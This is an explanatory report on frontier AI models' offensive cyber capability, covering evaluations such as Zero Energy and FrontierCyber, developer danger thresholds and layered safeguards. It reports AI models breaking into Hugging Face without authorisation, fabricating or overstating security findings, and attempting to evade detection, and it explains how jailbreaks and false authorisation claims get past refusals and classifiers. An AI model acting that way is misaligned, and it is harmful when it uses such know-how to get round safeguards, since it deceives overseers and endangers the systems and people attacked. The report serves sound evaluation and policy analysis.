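Despite these caveats, AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Its evaluators could have given the models larger budgets or better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work. A human expert could have steered the models away from dead ends. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and the two together might achieve more than either could alone.

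Zero Energy was also saturated the first time AISI used it, so the perfect scores hide any ability beyond what the range demands.

The description is sound if it refers to ability under the test conditions. The models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, so they can almost certainly get through a network with many good defences on their own. Their success rate against real companies could be lower, because a live network may require skills that Zero Energy didn't test, such as staying hidden from a security team. AISI has also said that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework.

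### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC published its own assessment on the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh argues that progress in AI has changed the risk calculation for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the centre called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", but warned against taking it as proof that AI can now reliably break into any hardened organisation.

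The centre went further on less well protected targets, calling it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British enterprise networks. Those most at risk do not meet Cyber Essentials, a scheme of basic protections that the NCSC runs, or its more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. This is a judgement, since AISI tested one simulated company and did not survey real ones. It is reasonable because a network without basic protections offers more openings than Zero Energy did, and models had already finished The Last Ones, which was weakly defended, in the spring.

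The NCSC also expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks. Detection would help somewhat if an organisation has people ready to respond, but very little if alerts are only read later.

Its advice starts with systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Organisations should disconnect whatever does not need to be online, put many of the remaining systems behind identity checks or a company VPN (a private connection for authorised users), and install security updates within hours rather than days. They should also monitor these systems continuously and be able to isolate and recover them. If an old internet-facing system can't be scanned, updated or monitored, its owner should plan to replace or remove it and, until then, assume an attacker may already be inside.

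For the rest of the network, the centre recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key held on the user's device. Where passkeys aren't possible, it recommends multi-factor authentication. It also asks organisations to keep tested backups, rehearse their response to an incident and remove software that its maker no longer supports.

The NCSC acknowledges that little of this is new. Its first priority is the internet-facing edge, the stage of an attack that Zero Energy tested least because of the configuration error. Securing the edge still makes sense because it gives intruders fewer places to start. Zero Energy more directly supports the advice on monitoring and recovery, since it shows that good internal defences may not stop a capable model when nobody is there to respond.

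The NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. For example, an organisation may have accepted a weakness in its internal network because exploiting it would take a skilled attacker days. That reasoning is weaker now that a model can do such work overnight. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

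## What do the strongest models still fail at, and why?

GPT-6 Astra got through Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every run it finished, but it failed 140 of the 226 challenges in a September 2026 test by Irregular. A large part of the difference is that Irregular's challenges involve phones, databases and other products in everyday use, some of which security researchers have examined for years.

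### Real products with no planted flaws

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* introduces a test suite of the same name. For each challenge, the testers fix the system, the goal and the model's starting position, including its tools, information and budget. The system might be a physical phone and the goal to read its contacts. The testers don't tell the model where to look, and it succeeds if it recovers a hidden flag.

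The testers also record partial progress. On one phone, they installed an app with an unusual name. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on a phone. If a model working through the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

The challenges contain no planted flaws, so their difficulty isn't known in advance. Irregular predicts it from features such as the programming language, the strength of the protections and how closely experts have already examined the code, then sorts the challenges into four bands. The table shows the September results and those from two other suites.

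| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 86 solved | 34 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 63% | 14% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 30% | 15% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 39% | 17% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (7 challenges) | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 59% | 27% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Short tasks: network attacks | 100% | 94% |
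| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 100% | 85% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 52% | 51% |

The difficulty bands only roughly matched the models' results. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. "Elite" is therefore a prediction of how hard a challenge will be, and some Elite challenges may be impossible.

Seven challenges is also a very small sample. If Astra had the same 39% chance of solving each Elite challenge as it had on a Hard one, it would fail all seven about 3% of the time (0.61^7). The Elite challenges are probably harder, but a model with a true success rate of 35% would still score zero about 5% of the time.

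A November test strengthened the evidence for the zero result. Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber on 288 challenges. Astra solved 96 and GPT-6 Cyber solved 90, a gap too small to rank them. Neither solved any of the 15 hardest, so by the same reasoning the upper limit on their success rate on those is about 18%.

Astra's overall rate fell from 38% in September to 33% in November, but this doesn't mean the model got worse, because test conditions change as software makers fix flaws, other flaws become public, and the testers add challenges. Sol's rate also changed with the conditions. It solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and 34 of 226 (15%) when the testers ran it again alongside Astra. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time.

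One of Sol's earlier successes depended on timing. The model worked from a fix that developers had added to their public code 55 minutes before the run began. Users did not receive the fix until four days after the run ended, so Sol could use it as a lead while their software still had the flaw.

### What "hardened" failures mean

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reports that finding in its system card, along with results from its own experts that appear to contradict it. Besides the browser attack described earlier, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating-system kernel and, within 12 hours, had a working exploit that gave an ordinary user higher privileges.

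Both results can be true, because the targets and the test conditions differed. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular's tests ran without public internet access. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened", which matters most when a developer decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Astra's failures are therefore good evidence about Irregular's targets under those test conditions, but they don't show that the model fails against hardened software in general.

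The successes also vary in importance. In one, Astra ran its own code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a complete attack would have needed a second flaw. In another, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them, which breaches the phone's rules but falls far short of controlling the phone. The most serious published example was a flaw in what was then the latest release of a widely used database system. It let Astra run code with the database server's privileges.

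### Why errors add up over long tasks

CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can carry an operation through many stages, including planning, adapting and recovering from setbacks. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. If that average weights every scenario equally, Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at those nine, and about three-quarters of its failures came in scenarios that it completed on another attempt. Inconsistent execution explains these failures better than a missing skill does.

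Small chances of error at each step add up over a long task, which helps explain how a capable model can be inconsistent. The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot retry has about a 19% chance of finishing (0.95^32). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, making a fifth as many errors, its chance rises to about 72%, almost four times as high.

Retries can make an even larger difference. If the model can retry each failed step once, and the two attempts are independent, it fails a step only when both attempts fail. With a 95% chance of success per attempt, it gets past each step 99.75% of the time (1 − 0.05²). Its chance of finishing all 32 steps then rises to about 92%.

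That figure is too optimistic for a real operation, because whatever made a model fail a step often makes it fail the next attempt too. The model may not know how an unusual protocol works, or it may have misread the network and still be acting on that mistake. The table shows how much this matters when the model succeeds on 95% of first attempts.

| Retries allowed per step | Share of failures that would recur on a retry | Chance of completing 32 steps |
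|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 19% |
| One | None beyond chance | 92% |
| One | Half | 44% |
| One | All | 19% |

Retrying helped Claude little in a 2025 competition for technology companies. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. If its early failures had been mostly bad luck, two more days should have produced many more solutions. Sol's results on SRE-Bench followed a similar pattern.

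One attempt can also affect the next. A failed exploit can crash the service the attacker needs, lock an account or alert a defender, so a second attempt may start from a worse position. But a failed attempt may also reveal something about the system, and an administrator's password found at step ten may make several later steps easy.

Claude Mythos Preview's first results on The Last Ones suggest that some steps are harder than others. It finished 3 of 10 attempts, as expected if it had about a 96.3% chance of completing each step. But if every step had the same chance, the seven unfinished attempts should have stopped after about 12 steps on average, and they averaged about 18. The model seems to have completed the early steps easily and then stalled at harder ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just seven unfinished attempts and a token limit may have cut some of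 them short.

GPT-5.6 Sol struggled with long tasks. Irregular observed that its performance fell when a task required sustained logical coherence or time-sensitive decisions, and that it was weak at orchestration (coordinating the parts of an operation) and operational security (not giving the operation away). These are expert judgements rather than results from experiments that varied one factor at a time. Astra's higher score on CyScenarioBench suggests that coherence and orchestration have improved. The published scores don't separately measure how either model handles time pressure.

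Accumulated error explains Astra's failures less well than Sol's. Astra worked for almost two days in a typical Zero Energy run and still reached the goal, so a long run alone doesn't make it fail. Accumulated error also can't fully explain failures on the Elite challenges, where a model can fail because it never finds a usable flaw.

### Staying undetected

Evasion has improved least of the abilities these tests measure. The tasks require a model to avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools. In Irregular's earlier tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 54% and Sol 56%. In September, Sol averaged 51% and Astra 52%. These differences are small enough to be chance, and the scores show no progress, even though Astra averaged 100% on the other two kinds of short task.

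Of the 22 short tasks, Astra solved 20 at least once, and Sol had solved all 22 at least once in the earlier test. Both of the tasks Astra never solved must have involved evasion, since it never failed in the other two categories. The difference is too small to show that Astra is worse at evasion, but it makes an undetected improvement less likely.

Irregular does not explain the flat scores. One plausible reason is that an intruder gets little feedback about detection. A failed exploit usually produces an error, but the intruder can't see the defender's alerts. This is conjecture. There were only a small number of tasks, so the scores may be flat simply because no current model can do a few of them.

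Detection also depends on the defender's tools. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff let several models search for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which had the same defences as the real one but held no real data. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of their aggressive behaviour as anomalous, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. The agents' goals were to gain privileges and reach data, not to stay hidden, so the exercise does not measure how well they could have avoided detection.

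### False findings

The same exercise produced the clearest evidence that models also overstate the security problems they find. When AISI had models review the platform's source code, they reported more "high" and "critical" problems than with any other method, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than reported or could not be exploited in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already covered by protections elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked. This method was the easiest to set up, but it needed the most human work because senior engineers had to spend so much time sorting the reports.

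Overstated findings also cause problems for attackers, who do not have to write a careful report but still lose time on false leads and may trigger an alert by acting on them. Anthropic has said that Claude fabricated some findings during a 2025 espionage campaign. There is no public estimate of how many operations have failed because of such errors.

Models that had to act on the live system gave more conclusive results. Both the autonomous agents and the models working under a human researcher found a real attack path that combined five steps and led to other users' data. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A model can therefore overstate many minor problems and still find a serious one that people have missed.

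### Cost and unfamiliar systems

Cost is a less convincing explanation for failure than it used to be. One model found the five-step path using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole two-week project used less than £1,000. OpenAI reports that in Irregular's tests, Astra cost about a third as much per successful solution as Sol, assuming the same price per token. Sol was no cheaper than GPT-5.5, so the saving came in a single generation of models.

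Cost per success can't be calculated for a target on which no model has succeeded. An evaluator who stops an unsuccessful run doesn't know whether the model would have succeeded with twice the budget or would never have found a way in. Cost may therefore still matter for the hardest targets, but the published results don't show how much.

Evidence about unfamiliar systems is thinner. OpenAI's internal test, Sandbox Bench, uses software similar to components of the company's own systems. Astra broke four of five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of 14 file parsers, and one of three proxies that control outgoing traffic. These samples are too small to show whether Astra finds some of these types of software harder to break than others. By Fisher's exact test, a split at least as uneven as the one between runtimes and parsers would occur about 14% of the time even if Astra found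 both equally easy.

Industrial equipment also looked like an obstacle until Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower. There are still too few public tests of specialised equipment to say whether the strongest models are bad at it, though Irregular plans to add embedded systems and peripheral hardware to FrontierCyber.

### Active defenders

Few of these tests include defenders who respond to the attack, and Zero Energy did not. Irregular says it could later add detection pressure to FrontierCyber, meaning a model would have to reach its goal without setting off alerts. This would still test whether the model avoids detection more than how it handles defenders' responses.

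Active defence would probably reduce success rates, because defenders would often notice a model that fails about half of its evasion tasks. Sol's difficulty with quick decisions would also matter more against defenders who respond. But these are inferences from separate tests. Until evaluators publish results for attacks with and without a responding team, under otherwise equal conditions, nobody can say whether defenders would stop most attempts by a model like Astra or only slow them down.

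### Which earlier limits have fallen

Several limits that looked important in 2024 and 2025 lasted less than two years. On Cybench, a public set of security tasks, most models scored below 25% through late 2024. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

| Limit in 2024 or 2025 | Later evidence | Status |
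|---|---|---|
| Most models scored below 25% on Cybench | The top score reached 82% in November 2025 | Fallen |
| No model could complete AISI's expert tasks before April 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later | Fallen |
| No model could complete a full attack on an AISI range | Models completed three ranges during 2026 | Fallen in simulations without active defenders |
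| Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, an elite contest, in 2025 | OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag set as too easy | Probably fallen, but with different tasks |
| Claude fabricated findings during an attack | Models overstated problems in AISI's cloud exercise | Still holds |
| No model had shown that it could beat a responding security team | Few tests include one | Untested |

The limits that developers reported in 2026 have not necessarily lasted longer. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, it wrote that Sol and Terra could not autonomously carry out attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. About two months later, the company judged that Astra had reached its Critical level. The weak evasion scores and the failures on FrontierCyber's hardest challenges still stand, but they come from only a few months of testing.

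Many attackers never run into these limits. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, yet "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Models' failure against the best-defended products does little to protect an organisation that leaves known flaws unfixed.

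## When is a model judged too dangerous to release without special protections?

Most large AI developers have policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger protections. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model that reaches a threshold may still be released. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, and released the model two days later with extra safeguards.

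### How much a model adds

A model is dangerous to the extent that it gives attackers uplift. For a given kind of attacker and target,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other available tools).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts on similar targets, and that 2% succeed with their existing tools and 5% with the model. The uplift is only 3 percentage points, but it raises the number of successful attacks from 20 to 50. A small uplift can therefore matter even when 95% of attempts still fail.

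The formula leaves out the number of attempts. If a model does most of the work cheaply, criminals may try more often. At 3,000 attempts and a 5% success rate, 150 attacks succeed, up from 20. Of the 130 additional successes, 30 come from the higher success rate on the original 1,000 attempts and 100 come from the 2,000 additional attempts.

Controlled trials such as RAND's can measure uplift directly, but a trial of that size, with 157 people in total, would miss many smaller effects. Researchers would need nearly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level.

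Developers combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's general process for assessing risk includes uplift trials, automated tests and assessments by outside experts, according to its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model can do, which evaluators can test without recruiting participants.

OpenAI still considers uplift when it analyzes threats. It asked whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs in each of three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

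### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two cybersecurity thresholds. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

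A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

The first condition is about exploits and the second is about whole operations, so a model could meet one without the other. For instance, a model might be excellent at finding browser flaws but unable to navigate a company network.

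The two levels also differ in when OpenAI must have safeguards in place. A High model needs them before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, because it could cause harm before any customer has access if it took unauthorised actions or was stolen.

OpenAI rates each model separately, even within the same family. Later in September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the Astra family. It rated both High and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

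### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development. The night before, the company had concluded from expert assessments and a few days of test results that it could not rule out Critical ability. Although it had not concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments and the protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

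Over the following weeks, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had already paused some training after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak support for this because of possible contamination. The two zero-days Astra found while taking the newer version of the test were more relevant. OpenAI ran these benchmarks with Daybreak Blue access because the default safeguards would have hidden some of Astra's ability.

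The most direct evidence came from the tests that OpenAI's experts supervised. Astra's browser attack let it run commands on the underlying computer, and its operating-system attack gave an ordinary user full control.

OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system test differ. According to the announcement, Astra combined several flaws into one attack. According to the system card, published two days later, the finished attack used only one flaw, although Astra had found others. Both accounts describe a working zero-day exploit, so the rating doesn't depend on which is right. But chaining flaws is a separate skill, and it is unclear whether Astra demonstrated it in this test.

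OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra had met. Its plain-language summary, about unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, closely matches the first, as does most of the evidence it published in September.

Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that OpenAI declined on 1 September to give a release date for Astra. The general release came on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's leadership had decided that the safeguards were sufficient, after a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue.

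### What "many" and "hardened" mean

The Critical definition does not specify a number of systems, a list of protections, a time limit or a success rate. People can therefore agree about what Astra did and still disagree about whether it crossed the threshold. The published tests used targets with very different protections.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Protections on the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
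| OpenAI's browser test, first build | Some of the public release's protections missing | Working attack |
| OpenAI's browser test, official release | Those of the public release | Working attack |
| OpenAI's operating-system test | A hardened configuration | Working attack |
| Irregular's published browser case | Sandbox switched off | Ran code, but a complete attack would need another flaw |
| Irregular's "fully hardened" targets | Full hardening, by Irregular's judgement | No success |
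| AISI's Zero Energy | Many network defences, but nobody responding | Reached the goal in every completed run |

The Critical definition requires success against "hardened" targets, while the High threshold uses the phrase "reasonably hardened" and Irregular used "fully hardened". OpenAI seems to place the Critical standard between the other two, but it has not published where the boundaries are.

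A product can sensibly be called hardened if its maker invests heavily in security and it is running with the protections users normally get. The official browser release meets that standard. A stricter definition also requires the owner to have switched on every optional protection and closed off the easier routes around them. The targets in Astra's published successes may not meet this stricter standard. The looser definition seems more useful for judging danger, because most people and organisations run software mostly with its default settings.

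The browser test also shows that how hardened a product is depends on its exact set-up. If OpenAI's experts had not checked their first build, they would have reported a success against a "hardened browser" that was easier to attack than the one people use. Naming the product is therefore not enough to show that a test met the definition.

"Many" is harder to justify from the published results. The system card mentions "several" expert-led evaluations but gives results for only two targets. If OpenAI had picked two hardened systems at random and Astra had broken both, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of such systems it could break would be 22% (the p for which p² = 0.05), which would still be a great many systems worldwide. But OpenAI did not choose the targets at random, and readers don't know how many others it tried or whether Astra failed on them.

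Irregular tested Astra on other targets. One of the zero-days Astra found let an outsider without a login read and change any data in a widely used cloud database system. The two products OpenAI chose are therefore unlikely to be the only ones Astra could break, although some of Irregular's targets had weaker protections.

Evidence for the second condition grew between September and December with the Zero Energy result, which AISI took as support for the Critical rating. A network is arguably not hardened if nobody responds to an intruder. That would be a fair objection to a claim that Astra can defeat a well-staffed company, but it is a weaker objection to the rating, because OpenAI's definition does not mention defenders who respond.

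Vague terms let a developer choose the interpretation that suits it after seeing the results. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation for Astra, but the wording doesn't require it to do so next time. OpenAI could reduce the problem by stating in advance which kinds of product count, which protections must be on and how many successes are enough.

Developers have some reason to avoid fixing too much in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required. The rapid saturation of ExploitBench also shows how quickly a fixed test can go out of date. But a developer could keep the definition of "hardened" stable and replace the tests as models improve.

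### Other developers' policies and the law

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The policy uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems.

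Anthropic has nevertheless restricted a model partly because of its cyber ability, by splitting it into Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company's formal process for assessing and reducing the risk of cyber offence is in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its better-known policy. Anthropic published the framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its cyber threshold by uplift: a model reaches it by helping enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to what people worry about than OpenAI's, but it is harder to test because an evaluator has to estimate how attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. DeepMind therefore also uses early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert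 before a model reaches the threshold.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Cyber offence is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It includes the risk that a model makes large, sophisticated attacks possible, lowers the barriers for malicious people or increases the damage they can do. Signatories must define their own levels of risk and justify why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

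An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as taking a very light-touch approach centred on transparency. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

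SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be one of the types listed in the law, and the type that mentions cyberattacks covers only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

| Document | What its cyber provision covers | What it requires |
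|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Zero-day exploits or novel attacks against hardened targets | Safeguards during development and before release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | No commitment triggered by cyber ability |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Cyber offence | Assessment and reduction of the risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Stronger security and limits on deployment |
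| EU Code of Practice | Help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Developer-defined risk levels and a justified decision |
| California's SB 53 | Very harmful attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | A published framework and incident reports |

These differences would affect how a real attack is judged. Suppose a criminal gang used a model as an assistant, directed every step and caused $2 billion in damage. The attack would fit the EU's description of cyber offence. It might fall outside the cyberattack part of California's definition, because people were in charge. OpenAI would also learn little from it about whether the model had reached Critical, since both conditions for that level concern what a model can do largely on its own.

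Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets a fixed level of cyber ability that makes a model too dangerous to release. Both require developers to set their own thresholds and explain them.

### Should a developer grade itself?

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, tested Astra against it, assessed the safeguards and decided to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. At both companies, the people who decide work for a business that earns money from releasing models.

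This doesn't always push a developer towards a lower rating. A high rating brings delays and frustrated customers, but it is also an advertisement for the model's power. OpenAI gave Astra the higher rating although Irregular's results would have let it argue for the lower one, so it does not seem to have played down the danger. Its other judgement, that the safeguards were good enough, deserves at least as much scrutiny because it allowed the release.

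Outsiders could check the judgement about Astra's ability more easily than the one about its safeguards. Irregular tested Astra's ability before release, and AISI published its own results three months later. Outside companies also tried to break the safeguards, but OpenAI's full argument for them is in an internal report. The public version leaves out details that could help attackers, which is a reasonable precaution but means the public cannot check part of the argument.

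Developers have practical reasons to grade their own models. They have the model first and can run long, expensive tests on unfinished versions. OpenAI gave its August warning within days of seeing the results. A regulator that had to request access, build its own tests and reach a formal decision would probably have taken longer.

Anthropic argues in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, because companies may differ greatly on what counts as a sound assessment. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments, would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators and be accountable to the government.

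Anthropic's commitments for its own models are more limited. The policy requires external review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. No level of cyber ability triggers one by itself. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the policy does not let them block a release.

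External grading has its own conflicts of interest, because evaluators may depend on developers for access to models and often for income. Anthropic tries to avoid this with a policy that excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on working with AI companies. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

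### Does ability measure risk?

A very capable model may do little harm if few people can use it and its safeguards work, while a weaker one may do a lot if thousands of criminals have it. A rough formula is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose one model makes possible a single extra attack on a hardened system, which causes $1 billion in damage. Another makes possible 30,000 extra ransom attacks on poorly protected businesses, each causing $50,000 in damage. The second model's attacks cause $1.5 billion in damage in total, and may not require defeating any hardened target. OpenAI's High threshold is meant to capture some of this danger by focusing on whether a model helps scale up operations, but whether a model moves up to Critical depends on what it can do against difficult targets.

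A model can pose a risk even if it fails against the best-protected targets. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model failed on fully hardened targets. Most real systems have weaker protection than those targets.

Defenders of ability thresholds can reply that the thresholds are meant to trigger protections rather than to estimate harm. A developer needs to know what a model could do without safeguards before it can decide how strong the safeguards should be. If it tested the model only with safeguards in place, a dangerous model could get a low rating and then become dangerous again as soon as someone broke the safeguards or stole the weights.

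Judging the model by its likely users would also miss a danger that OpenAI considers, which is that a model could attack a system without authorisation even when its user has no harmful intent. This danger depends more on the model's ability and behaviour than on how many criminals have access to it.

An ability threshold also doesn't measure benefits. Fried quotes the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that Astra's capabilities "can and will help defenders find and fix serious weaknesses", but that without appropriate safeguards they could make attackers more effective. A model that helped defenders far more than attackers would still reach Critical if it met either condition. Reaching the threshold therefore shows that a model needs protections, but not how strict they should be.

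Uplift has a different weakness, because it depends on what other developers have already released. Suppose several companies offer models that each raise attackers' success rate from 2% to 5%. Out of every 1,000 attacks, 30 more succeed than if none of these models existed. But if attackers could switch freely between the models, removing any one of them would make almost no difference. Each company could truthfully report an uplift close to zero while the extra attacks continued.

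Anthropic's policy distinguishes absolute risk, the danger a model poses in itself, from marginal risk, the danger it adds to what other models already pose. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It must still acknowledge a significant absolute risk in its risk reports, even if the marginal risk is small. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the marginal risk being small, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. However, not every report has to cover cyberattacks, so Anthropic might not need that approval to make the same argument about a model's cyber risk.

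## How do safeguards stop a general-release model from helping an attacker?

A customer who asks an AI model to write a working exploit for a newly published flaw in a web server might be a penetration tester checking a client's system or a criminal trying to break into a stranger's. Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra probably have the skill to write it, so their developers rely on safeguards to keep it from the criminal. The model may refuse, a classifier may stop the exchange, or the developer may close the account after a later review. No single safeguard is reliable, but the next one may still catch an attacker who gets past the first.

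### Trained refusals

Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. They reward it for declining these requests and for helping with acceptable ones, and it learns to use wording and context to tell the two apart. OpenAI tested these refusals with cyber jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to help despite its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

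Astra did not refuse the remaining 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. But an attacker can try again. If five attempts were independent, at least one would get past Astra's refusals about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915^5), and past Sol's about 93% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and even when a model doesn't refuse, its answer may be useless or a classifier may stop it.

Anthropic's results also suggest that refusals alone are not enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model they share gave harmless responses to 94.67% of clearly harmful requests when testers ran it without its extra safeguards, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5. The test covers 16 subjects, so the figures are weak evidence about hacking in particular. The newer model was also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another general-release model, to accept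 claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This matters for the web-server request because a criminal can claim to be a penetration tester as easily as a real one can. In long conversations on various harmful subjects, the newer model also sometimes gave way on a point where it had earlier held firm.

### Classifiers and the hand-over to a weaker model

Fable's classifiers work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A separate language model then examines anything the probe flags as possibly related to cybersecurity, and the two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. SC Media described the same two-stage design in Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June.

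This arrangement saves computing power. The probe can check all traffic with little extra computation because it uses numbers that the model has to compute anyway, and the classifier, which needs more computation, runs on only a small part of the traffic. Activations may also reveal the purpose of a request whose wording hides it, because the model has to interpret the request before it can answer. OpenAI added activation classifiers to its safeguards with GPT-5.6 and built on them for Astra.

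Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, which it altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks its automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

If the classifiers block the web-server request, it usually goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which may help, help partly or refuse. This hand-over adds no danger, because an attacker could use Opus 4.8 directly. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds only as long as an attacker can't stop the classifiers from firing.

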